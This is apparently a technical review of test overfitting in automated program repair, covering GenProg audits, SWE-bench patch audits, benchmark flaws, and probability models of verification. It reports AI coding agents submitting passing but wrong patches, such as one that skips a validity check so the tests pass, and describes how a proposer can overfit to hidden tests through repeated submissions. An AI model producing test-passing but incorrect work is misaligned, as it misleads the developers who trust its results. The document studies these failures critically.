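Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass, 5 were correct, covering 2 of the 105 defects. Qi and colleagues classed 36 of the 105 as deliberate changes in functionality, which leaves the 69 real defects that Long and Rinard use. Long and Rinard credit GenProg with only one success, so the other was presumably among the 36. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in each incorrect patch they analysed, so the judgments do not rest on opinion alone. Under the same scrutiny, the patches from the original GenProg experiments, reported in two early papers, were wrong for 9 of the 11 defects, and the two correct ones were for example programs of under 30 lines.

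Nearly all the plausible patches amounted to deleting something, often a feature that only the failing test used, such as POST requests in nullhttpd. In one libtiff defect, an integer overflow check fired when it should not have. The patches removed the check, which brought back a known security hole that let an attacker run code remotely. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

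Kali only deletes or disables code. It tries three kinds of edit on the 500 most suspicious statements: forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, inserting a `return`, and removing the statement. With fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, it still found plausible patches for as many defects as AE and for more than GenProg. It also found three correct patches, because deletion is sometimes the right fix. For two of them, the developers had also just deleted an `if` statement.

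On this benchmark, passing the tests was hardly evidence of repair, since Kali, which only deletes code and cannot write new logic, passed just as often. This makes Kali a useful control. If it passes a project's tests on many bugs, those tests are too weak to select patches. Its patches could also show a developer where to look, since many of them changed the same line or function as the developers' fix.

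Qi and colleagues then asked whether better tests would have helped GenProg find correct patches. They repaired the harness, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran every search that had ended in a wrong patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added one more test for each of those two defects, GenProg produced no patches. Either its candidate space contained no correct patch for the defects they reran, or its search could not find one.

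### Judging patches with a second set of tests

Reading patches is slow, and readers disagree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments per patch. All five judgments matched for only 118 patches. An alternative is to give the repair tool one set of tests and judge its patches with another.

Smith, Barr and colleagues did this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) with 998 buggy programs from a beginners' course at the University of California, Davis. The programs came from six assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and the tool KLEE generated most of the other by finding inputs that reach every branch of the model solution. When GenProg or RSRepair used one suite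 to build a patch, the researchers tested the patch with the other.

The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite did not test. A later paper reports that GenProg's patches passed an average of 68.7% of the independent tests, RSRepair's 72.1% and AE's 64.2%. Suites with better coverage led to better patches. Pruning unnecessary edits, as GenProg does after its search, did not reduce overfitting. RSRepair did the most damage to programs that already passed most of their tests and often left them worse than before, so these patches also lacked relative correctness.

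The students overfitted too. They could submit as often as they liked, and after each submission they learned how many of the instructor's tests had passed, but not which ones. Neither tool overfitted significantly less than the students did. Students are a modest standard for comparison, but their overfitting suggests that people as well as machines can overfit when they work towards a score from an incomplete set of tests.

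The same group later studied larger programs. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (2020), Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four tools on 357 bugs from five Java projects in Defects4J. The tools were GenProg, RSRepair, PAR and SimFix, a newer tool that adapts similar code from the same project. Each found patches for 10.6% to 19.0% of the bugs. Depending on the tool, 13.8% to 46.1% of the patches passed every independent test (the paper's introduction gives the upper figure as 41.6%), and a patch typically broke more functionality than it repaired.

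These percentages look much worse than the earlier ones partly because a patch that passes 70% of the independent tests counts as 70% in the student experiment but as a failure here. The two papers also differ on coverage. Motwani and colleagues found that suites with higher coverage were associated with slightly worse patches, although the effect was extremely small. They say the earlier work used suite size as a proxy for coverage and did not control for other differences between bugs. This leaves the benefit of coverage in doubt, at least for these tools. Who wrote the tests seems to matter more, since in both papers patches built with human-written tests were usually better than patches built with generated ones.

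A second test suite has gaps too, so some patches that pass both suites are still wrong. It can also contain incorrect expected results and fail a correct patch.

All these figures describe patches, but a developer using a repair tool may care more about how many patches there are to read. Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, asked how large the problem is in practice, and proposed a random choice among passing patches as a baseline for tools that try to filter out the wrong ones. The baseline is simple to calculate. If n patches pass and c of them are correct, a developer who reads them in random order will on average reach a correct one after

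(n + 1) / (c + 1) patches

If only one of two passing patches is correct, a developer who reads them in random order will read 1.5 patches on average to find it. With one correct patch among a hundred, the average is 50.5. If the tool stops after two passing patches, the developer reads at most two, even if both are wrong. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) have proposed a method for benchmarking patch filters under practical conditions.

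This is a fair objection to treating overfitting as fatal, but it assumes that someone reviews the patches and can recognize the correct one. An agent that submits the first patch that passes the tests has no such reviewer, so the share of wrong patches matters most.

### Audits of AI-written patches

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three systems, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

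They first ran every test in each project, instead of only the test files that the developers' fix had changed. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something the developers' fix did not, and would have lowered the systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

They then compared each patch with the developers' fix, using a tool they call PatchDiff:

1. It runs the developers' tests on both patched versions and traces which functions lead to the changed code.
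2. It selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly.
3. For each one, it asks a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to write a test that passes on one version and fails on the other.
4. It runs each test 20 times on both versions, and keeps the test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

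One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy, the algebra library. Creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even if the coordinates were integers. The developers fixed the check for imaginary coordinates, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The error went away and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The patch resolves the complaint in the issue but is no more correct than the original code, which did reject imaginary coordinates, if only by accident. GenProg's patch for libtiff made the same kind of mistake when it removed a faulty overflow check.

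Eleven of the 22 wrong patches were regressions like this one. Another six were partial fixes. In one, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn was supposed to accept fractions between 0 and 1 for one setting, but the patched version still failed for some of them. Three more patches made unnecessary changes that broke something, and two contained plain coding errors in branches that no test reached. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22.

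Most of the undecided cases are due to incomplete issue reports. One report described an error that the plotting library Matplotlib raised when a user tried to save a figure in Python's pickle format. Both CodeStory's patch and the developers' fix removed the error. After the figure was reloaded, though, its link to its drawing surface was empty with CodeStory's patch but still available with the developers' fix. The report doesn't specify which behaviour the users needed.

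Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. They apply the rate from the hand inspection (22 of 77) to all 260 differing patches, then add the 23 patches that failed the wider tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged. This counts the 51 undecided patches in the inspection as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Nobody inspected the 594 patches that neither check flagged, and both figures count those as correct too.

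These patches more often added behaviour, whereas GenProg's mostly removed it. In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the difference from the developers' patch came from a change the developers had not made, and in only 4 from a missing one. The three systems solved between 53% and 62% of the tasks, well below the best scores of early 2026, so current agents could have a quite different error rate.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new tests to find weak existing ones. If a patch that passed the official tests gave a different result from the developers' fix on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The official test only covered data missing from both inputs, so a patch that raised an error when just one input had missing data still passed.

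They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that partly overlaps with Verified. Of the patches that passed these tests, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong in Verified. These percentages cover only the tasks known to have weak tests, so the rate for each full benchmark must be lower unless other weak tests went unnoticed.

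Yu and colleagues also found errors in the code that reads the test logs. In one Django task, the log entry for a test ran over two lines, and the parser recorded "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Such errors hid test failures in 64 patches in the Lite benchmark and 79 in Verified. Some of the patches counted as passing had therefore not passed the tests, as had happened with GenProg ten years earlier.

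### Tests that reject valid fixes

The oracle can also reject correct patches. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit that led OpenAI to drop that benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a valid fix need not have. For one task in the code checker pylint, the test file imports a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different one fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue did not describe. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

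OpenAI selected tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% total for flawed tasks is weak evidence about the other 362. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. Epoch AI also leaves out of its own evaluations 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, so a task can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch or the tests.

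OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a review by engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some tests were too strict, and others had such low coverage that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

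The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low test coverage could explain some of those passes, and memory could explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers thought nearly impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's later release history. A patch like that may well be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

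False rejections lower the share of passing patches that are correct, because they remove correct patches from that group. They also affect studies that start from the benchmark's verdicts. For example, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) treats every patch that failed the grader as one the project's maintainers would have rejected.

### Why the rates should not be pooled

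These audits shouldn't be averaged into one error rate because their figures measure different things, even where the numbers are close. Yu and colleagues' 28.4% is the share of patches that were wrong, among tasks with weak tests. Wang and colleagues' 29.6% is the share of all passing patches that differed from the developers' fix, whether or not they were wrong. Their 28.6% is the share that were certainly wrong among patches already known to differ from that fix.

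Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and audits of patch checking but declined to calculate a pooled rate for this reason. They propose instead that researchers record five things about every verdict on a patch. The examples in the table come from the audits above.

| Dimension | What to record | How the audits differ |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where the tests came from, and what the proposer saw of them | GenProg searched with the tests that judged it; SWE-bench keeps the deciding tests back |
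| Behavioural scope | Which behaviour the tests cover | The wider developer tests cover a whole project; PatchDiff stays near the changed code |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from | The instructor's tests came from the assignment text; PatchDiff and UTBoost rely on the developers' fix |
| Execution integrity | Whether the tests ran properly and the harness recorded the results correctly | PHP crashes counted as passes; the SWE-bench parser misread test names |
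| Label adjudication | Who decided that a patch was wrong, and what happened to unclear cases | Qi and colleagues had a test exposing each fault; Wang and colleagues left 51 of 77 cases open |

A difference in any one of these can change the rate even if the patches stay the same. The last can change it a lot, as the gap between 11% and 31% shows. A project that strengthens the tests for the same benchmark can still get a different figure. SWE-ABS, covered in a later section, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing submissions, or about 20%. The profile is not a quality score, and Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether different people would fill it in the same way.

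Results are safer to compare within one study than across studies. In one, the wider developer tests and PatchDiff ran on the same 877 patches. Both flagged 45 of them. Neither check could have replaced the other, because the tests alone flagged another 23 and PatchDiff alone flagged another 215.

The two generations of tools can still be roughly compared. Of the 110 GenProg patches that really passed their tests, 105 (95%) were wrong, compared with an estimated 11% to 31% for the three AI systems. Differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the second premise is probably much closer to true for AI-written patches on SWE-bench than it was for GenProg. The audits cannot show how much of the improvement comes from better proposers and how much from hiding the deciding tests, because both changed at once.

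## How much a passed test says about a patch

Wang and colleagues estimated that between 11% and 31% of the passing patches from three AI systems were wrong. That share depends on the proposer as well as the tests. Passing the same test suite can be strong evidence that one proposer's patch is correct but weak evidence for another's, and basic probability is enough to calculate the difference.

### From a pass to a probability

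Take one bug and a proposer that writes each candidate patch independently of the others. Three numbers describe the situation:

- p is the chance that a candidate is correct.
- t is the chance that a correct candidate passes the tests.
- f is the chance that a wrong candidate passes them.

Perfect tests would have t = 1 and f = 0. Suppose instead that t is 0.95 and f is 0.10, and that the proposer writes 1,000 candidates. The table shows the results for an easier bug, with p = 0.30, and a harder one, with p = 0.02.

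| | Easier bug | Harder bug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 300 | 20 |
| Correct candidates that pass | 285 | 19 |
| Wrong candidates | 700 | 980 |
| Wrong candidates that pass | 70 | 98 |
| Share of passing candidates that are correct | 285 / 355 ≈ 0.80 | 19 / 117 ≈ 0.16 |

The last row is the precision of acceptance, the chance that a patch is correct given that it passed:

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

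The tests are equally good in both columns. But on the harder bug, there are 49 wrong candidates for every correct one, so even though only a tenth of the wrong ones pass, they still outnumber the correct ones by about 5 to 1.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, which is 9.5 here. For the easier bug, the odds go from 7:3 against to about 4:1 in favour. For the harder bug, they go from 49:1 against to about 5:1 against.

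The value of f also depends on the proposer, because it is an average over the mistakes the proposer tends to make. With the three tests for the February function, f is close to 0 for a proposer that makes random edits and 1 for a proposer whose only mistake is the century rule. Long and Rinard's ratio of hundreds of wrong passing patches to each correct one therefore doesn't give a value of f for a language model. Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Their three systems made 1,500 attempts, of which 877 passed. If the tests rejected no correct patches, error shares of 11% and 31% among the passing patches imply values of f of about 0.13 and 0.30. Any false rejections would push both values higher, so 0.10 is, if anything, a little low.

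Precision is far more sensitive to false acceptances than to false rejections. For the harder bug, cutting f, the rate at which wrong patches pass, from 0.10 to 0.01 raises precision from 0.16 to 0.66. Raising t, the rate at which correct patches pass, from 0.95 to 1 raises it only to 0.17. The kind of defect in a test suite therefore matters as well as the number. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks of a test suite for coding agents, of which 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted incorrect work. Those 2 could do more harm than the 24 in a loop that keeps sampling until something passes.

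### Drawing more candidates

Now suppose the loop draws up to N candidates and returns the first one that passes. Each draw passes with probability

s = tp + f(1 − p)

All N draws fail with probability (1 − s)^N. If one of them passes, it is correct with the probability given by the precision formula, whichever draw it was. So the chance that the loop returns a correct patch is

success after N draws = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

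*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula applies to a loop that draws all N candidates and picks at random from those that pass.

The chance that at least one of the N candidates is correct, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table compares coverage with what the loop returns.

| Draws | Easier bug: coverage | Easier bug: correct patch returned | Harder bug: coverage | Harder bug: correct patch returned | Harder bug: wrong patch returned |
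|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

With 100 draws on the harder bug, a correct patch is probably among the candidates, but the loop returns one only 16% of the time. More draws make it more likely that some patch passes, but they do not change the share of passing patches that are correct. The loop's success rate cannot exceed that share, the precision, however large the budget. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the chance of returning a correct patch by about 5 percentage points and the chance of returning a wrong one by about 24.

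If f is 0, as with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, the limit disappears and more draws always help. If t is 0, more draws may never help. In the pylint task from OpenAI's audit, for example, a thousand working fixes would all fail unless one happened to name a function `get_annotation`.

### Why a late pass deserves less trust

For a single bug with a known p, a pass on the hundredth draw is just as strong evidence that the patch is correct as a pass on the first. But developers rarely know p, and a run of failures is evidence that it is low.

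Suppose half of a project's bugs are like the easier one above and half are like the harder one. If the first candidate passes, it has a 64% chance of being correct. Candidates fail 64.5% of the time on easier bugs and 88.3% of the time on harder ones, so after ten failures in a row the odds are about 23 to 1 that the bug is a harder one. If the eleventh candidate then passes, it has a 24% chance of being correct.

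*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in mathematics. The study grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic check, and human experts regraded a sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% of the sampled answers wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. The same reasoning applies to any independent attempts at tasks of mixed difficulty, including attempts to write patches. A proposer that reads the test results between attempts needs different stopping rules, which the next section covers.

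A loop that reports only "all tests pass" leaves out how many candidates failed first. Recording that number takes almost no effort, and reviewers would be able to use it to decide which patches to read most carefully.

### Weak models with unlimited attempts

Much of the current debate about these limits goes back to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, in which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its code passed the tests.

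The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each has an extended version with many more tests. The original tests served as the oracle, and a solution counted as correct if it passed the extended tests. In one exercise, the task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model called CodeGen wrote a solution that rounded each number down to an integer, which passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

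Stroebl and colleagues used at least 200 solutions per HumanEval exercise from each model, and 50 per MBPP exercise. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of passing solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched it even with an infinite number of attempts.

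Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises the researchers kept, and on 128 of the 321 they kept from MBPP. The extended tests also had faults. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP exercises because every solution from every model that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was an error in how the extended tests compared large numbers.

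They then penalized wrong answers. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong solution that passed lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing solution earned 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even though the attempts themselves lost no points. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

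The precision formula explains these results. If a wrong patch costs c times what a correct one is worth, returning a passing patch pays off on average only when

precision > c / (1 + c)

When c is 4, precision must be above 0.80. Patches for the easier bug barely meet this threshold, at 0.803, and patches for the harder one never do. In the mixed project, precision falls with each failure, so the developer should eventually give up. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.50 and the developer should stop after the fourth attempt.

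The exact limits shouldn't be applied to current agents, because the models are old, the exercises are a few lines long, and Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the original tests never rejected a correct solution. They also couldn't explain why errors rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama. For current agents too, though, the best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong patch would do.

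The two papers use "false positive rate" in different ways. In Stroebl and colleagues' main comparison of models, it is the share of passing solutions that are wrong, and it falls as models improve. In Iyengar's paper, it is f, the share of wrong solutions that pass, and it rises as models improve, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Both trends can hold because stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder to catch. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5%, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and has an f of 31%. If every correct solution passes, about 12% of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. A team that switches to a better model can therefore expect more of its passing solutions to be correct, but it cannot reuse its old estimate of f.

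### The case for many attempts

The strongest evidence for repeated sampling comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They had an agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 attempt each task in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times, starting from scratch each time. The agent solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Sampling could also be cheaper than using a better model. With the same agent software, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

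Coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts. For most models and tasks, a curve of this form fitted it well:

log(coverage) ≈ a × N^b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The formula for a single bug, 1 − (1 − p)^N, rises much faster, but it does not describe a set of bugs that vary in difficulty. In an example Iyengar takes from Brown and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

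These results support the first premise, that a correct patch turns up among the candidates, but they don't show that a loop could pick it out. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's hidden tests to decide whether any of the 250 patches had succeeded, and in ordinary work developers usually add such tests along with their fix. The 56% is therefore what the agent could achieve with a selector as good as those tests, and it includes any wrong patches that they accept.

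Repeated attempts also give a bad patch more chances to pass a flaky test, one whose result varies from run to run. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had flaky tests. In two tasks, the developers' fix puts the items of a Python set in a definite order. Some of the model's patches did not, so they passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. The overall results were similar after the tasks with flaky tests were removed.

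Without an automatic check, the model produced correct answers far more often than the selection methods chose them. On the MATH problems, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised Llama 3 8B's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. The researchers tried choosing the most common answer, which fails when the correct one is rare, and scoring the answers with a separate model. Over the same range, the best improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

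### More samples or more checking

A team with a fixed budget has to divide it between generating candidates and checking them. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, bases this decision on a small trial. The team chooses a set of tasks where it can find out which candidates are correct, and typically draws 8 to 64 candidates for each. SPLIT uses the results to estimate how p, t and f vary across tasks, then calculates the expected success of each possible plan. A plan specifies which models to sample, how often to sample them, and how many checks to run or how strict to make them.

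Iyengar tested SPLIT on published data from mathematics, science questions and code, using some of the tasks for the trial and the rest for evaluation. The plans it chose came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For instance, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because a small budget was too small for even one sample from it.

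The patch data came from 492 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent had attempted each task 22 times, and a language model had read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. With one attempt per task, the agent solved 32.5% of the tasks. Discarding every patch rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no filter for a single attempt, a lenient filter for two attempts, and a stricter filter for four or more. However, the benchmark gives a wrong patch the same score as no patch. A developer who would rather have no patch than a wrong one might want the filter even for a single attempt.

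The success formula also implies that once a candidate has passed, further independent draws for the same bug cannot raise the chance of returning a correct patch. The loop can therefore stop there and use the rest of its budget on unsolved bugs. In Iyengar's simulation on programming problems, reallocating the budget this way raised the overall success rate by roughly half a percentage point. The gain was small because none of the models could solve most of the problems.

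SPLIT depends on the trial resembling later work. Iyengar's forecasts from a few of the oldest systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified badly underestimated what later systems would achieve. A team would have to repeat the trial when it changed models. SPLIT also assumes the trial's labels are correct, so if they come from weak tests, the resulting plan will be for passing weak tests.

The problem is easier if the final check is exact. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) assumes that it is, and looks for the way to reach a pass with the fewest resources when each check uses many. A lightweight scoring model ranks the candidates, and the best policy is to check a candidate only if its chance of passing is above a certain threshold. The paper's algorithm finds a suitable balance between sampling and checking without knowing those chances in advance. On competitive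 programming problems, it used 5.5 times fewer resources on average than the most efficient fixed plan with the same success rate. In software repair, where the final check is usually a test suite, the algorithm would reduce the resources needed to find a plausible patch, but the suite's precision would still limit how often that patch was correct.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Adding a second check can raise precision in a way that extra samples cannot. If the new check has the same t and f as the old one and makes independent errors, it multiplies the odds by 9.5 again. For the harder bug, precision rises from 0.16 with one check to 0.65 with two and 0.95 with three.

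Independence is hard to achieve. Running the same test suite twice gives the same result unless the tests are flaky. Two language models asked to review a patch may have learned from similar data and so overlook the same fault. In the extreme case, one wrong patch in ten passes every check of a given kind, and the other nine fail them all. Then f is still 0.10 for each check, but the second and third checks catch no wrong patches that the first missed.

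Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the cases in between. Each wrong answer has its own chance of fooling a check, written α. If correct answers always pass, the precision of the answers that pass k checks in a row is

precision after k checks = p / (p + (1 − p) × average of α^k)

If α is the same for every wrong answer, this is the independent case. If it varies, the early checks remove the wrong answers that are easy to catch, leaving those most likely to pass the later checks. Each new check therefore adds less than the one before. Some wrong answers may have an α of 1, which means they pass every time. If 5% of the wrong patches for the harder bug are like this, no number of such checks can raise precision above 0.29.

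The table gives Han's results for an example in which half the answers are correct at the start and a wrong answer passes a single check 30% of the time on average. In the last two columns, the checks can also reject correct answers, which pass 67% of the time on average.

| Checks in a row | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Independent, with false rejections | Correlated, with false rejections |
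|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 98.2% | 99.97% | 75.1% |

With five checks, someone who assumed independence would expect 2 wrong answers in 1,000 and get 47. In the last column, precision peaks at five checks and falls to 62.3% at twenty. In this example, correct answers that pass almost every time are rarer than wrong answers that do, so a long series of checks removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. Han's evidence comes from theory and simulated data, and the decline depends on the distributions chosen for the example. This evidence shows that extra checks can do harm, but not how often they do in practice.

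Experiments with language models as judges have found strong correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

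Iyengar found that extra judging can help on one task and make little difference on another. Each call went to one of eight judges at random, and the majority decided. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026, and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. Precision fell because acceptance of wrong answers grew by the larger factor. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote tended to accept them. The final success rate changed little, by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change made the judges accept fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, and the success rate rose by up to 4.8 points.

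The same problem affects votes among candidate patches, like the one Agentless uses. Software engineers studied it long before language models, in work on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system combines their outputs. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and reports that combining versions improves reliability on average. But the improvement can be much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. In Iyengar's data, assuming independent failures overstated the gain from mixing two models by up to about 7 percentage points.

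A team can measure the correlation before paying for more checks. In Han's method, the team collects wrong answers from the proposer it uses, runs the check twice on each, and compares how often both runs accept the answer with how often a single run does. The answers have to come from that proposer because a judge may catch other systems' errors and still miss these. If the correlation is high, a check that relies on different evidence is a better use of money than another of the same kind. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the wider developer tests and PatchDiff relied on different evidence, and each flagged patches the other missed.

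## Using test results to revise a patch

The formulas in the previous section assume that the proposer writes each candidate without seeing the test results of earlier ones, so the results affect which candidate is selected but not what the candidates contain. Most coding agents instead run a test, read the failure and edit the same patch. The third premise is that passing the tests is still good evidence that a patch is correct after it has been revised in this way.

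### What changes when the proposer sees a result

Suppose a proposer working on the February function reads the message "1900: expected 28, got 29". If its earlier patch ignored century years, it may now write the full rule, which raises p, the chance that a candidate is correct. But a wrong patch written in response to the message will probably get 1900 right too, which raises f, the chance that a wrong candidate passes. The table uses invented numbers to show the combined effect, with correct candidates passing 95% of the time in both columns.

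| | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a candidate is correct (p) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a wrong candidate passes (f) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a correct patch that passes | 0.285 | 0.475 |
| Chance of a wrong patch that passes | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Share of passing patches that are correct | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Test feedback can therefore produce more correct patches while making each passing patch less likely to be correct. Some studies of revision count the bugs fixed, while others measure the share of passing patches that are wrong, so they can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

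A patch can overfit to a test even when the test's contents are hidden. Suppose the harness hides the 1900 test and reports only "pass" or "fail". A proposer that suspects century years could submit a patch with an exception for 1700, then one for 1800, then one for 1900, and the third would pass. Because the results shaped the patch, the test counts as visible even though the proposer never saw it. The students in Smith and colleagues' experiment overfitted in the same way, although they learned only how many tests had passed. A test stays held out only if the loop runs it once, after the last edit.

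### Revising against tests that a model wrote

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured this on the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they took one patch from Agentless and one reproduction test from e-Otter++, a system that writes tests from issue reports. The same language model powered both. If the patch failed the test, a refinement loop began:

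1. The model reads the test logs, the test and the changed functions, and decides whether to modify the code or the test.
2. It makes the change, with hints such as the suspected faulty line.
3. If the test now fails on the old code and passes on the new code, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise the loop keeps the new version only if it scores higher on a formula that includes how many of the changed lines the test runs. It tries again, up to 15 times.

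The benchmark's own tests then judged the patches.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Initial patches that passed the model-written test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the benchmark's evaluation | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passing patches added by refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the benchmark's evaluation | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All passing patches after refinement | 251 | 198 |
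| Of these, failed the benchmark's evaluation | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Most of the patches that refinement added were wrong, but it added so few that the overall error rate rose by only three or four percentage points. For Claude, refinement added eight good patches, but the net gain was only five tasks. One of the eight tasks already had a patch that passed the benchmark's tests, and refinement broke two other tasks that had been fine.

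In one Django task, the admin pages displayed JSON values in Python's notation, with single quotes. The refined patch converted values to JSON and, if the conversion failed, displayed the placeholder for an empty field. It passed the model-written test, which checked one simple value. The benchmark's test also included a value that JSON cannot represent. The page should show that value unchanged, but the patch displayed it as empty, so it failed. The issue does not mention such values, but few users would want a page to hide their data.

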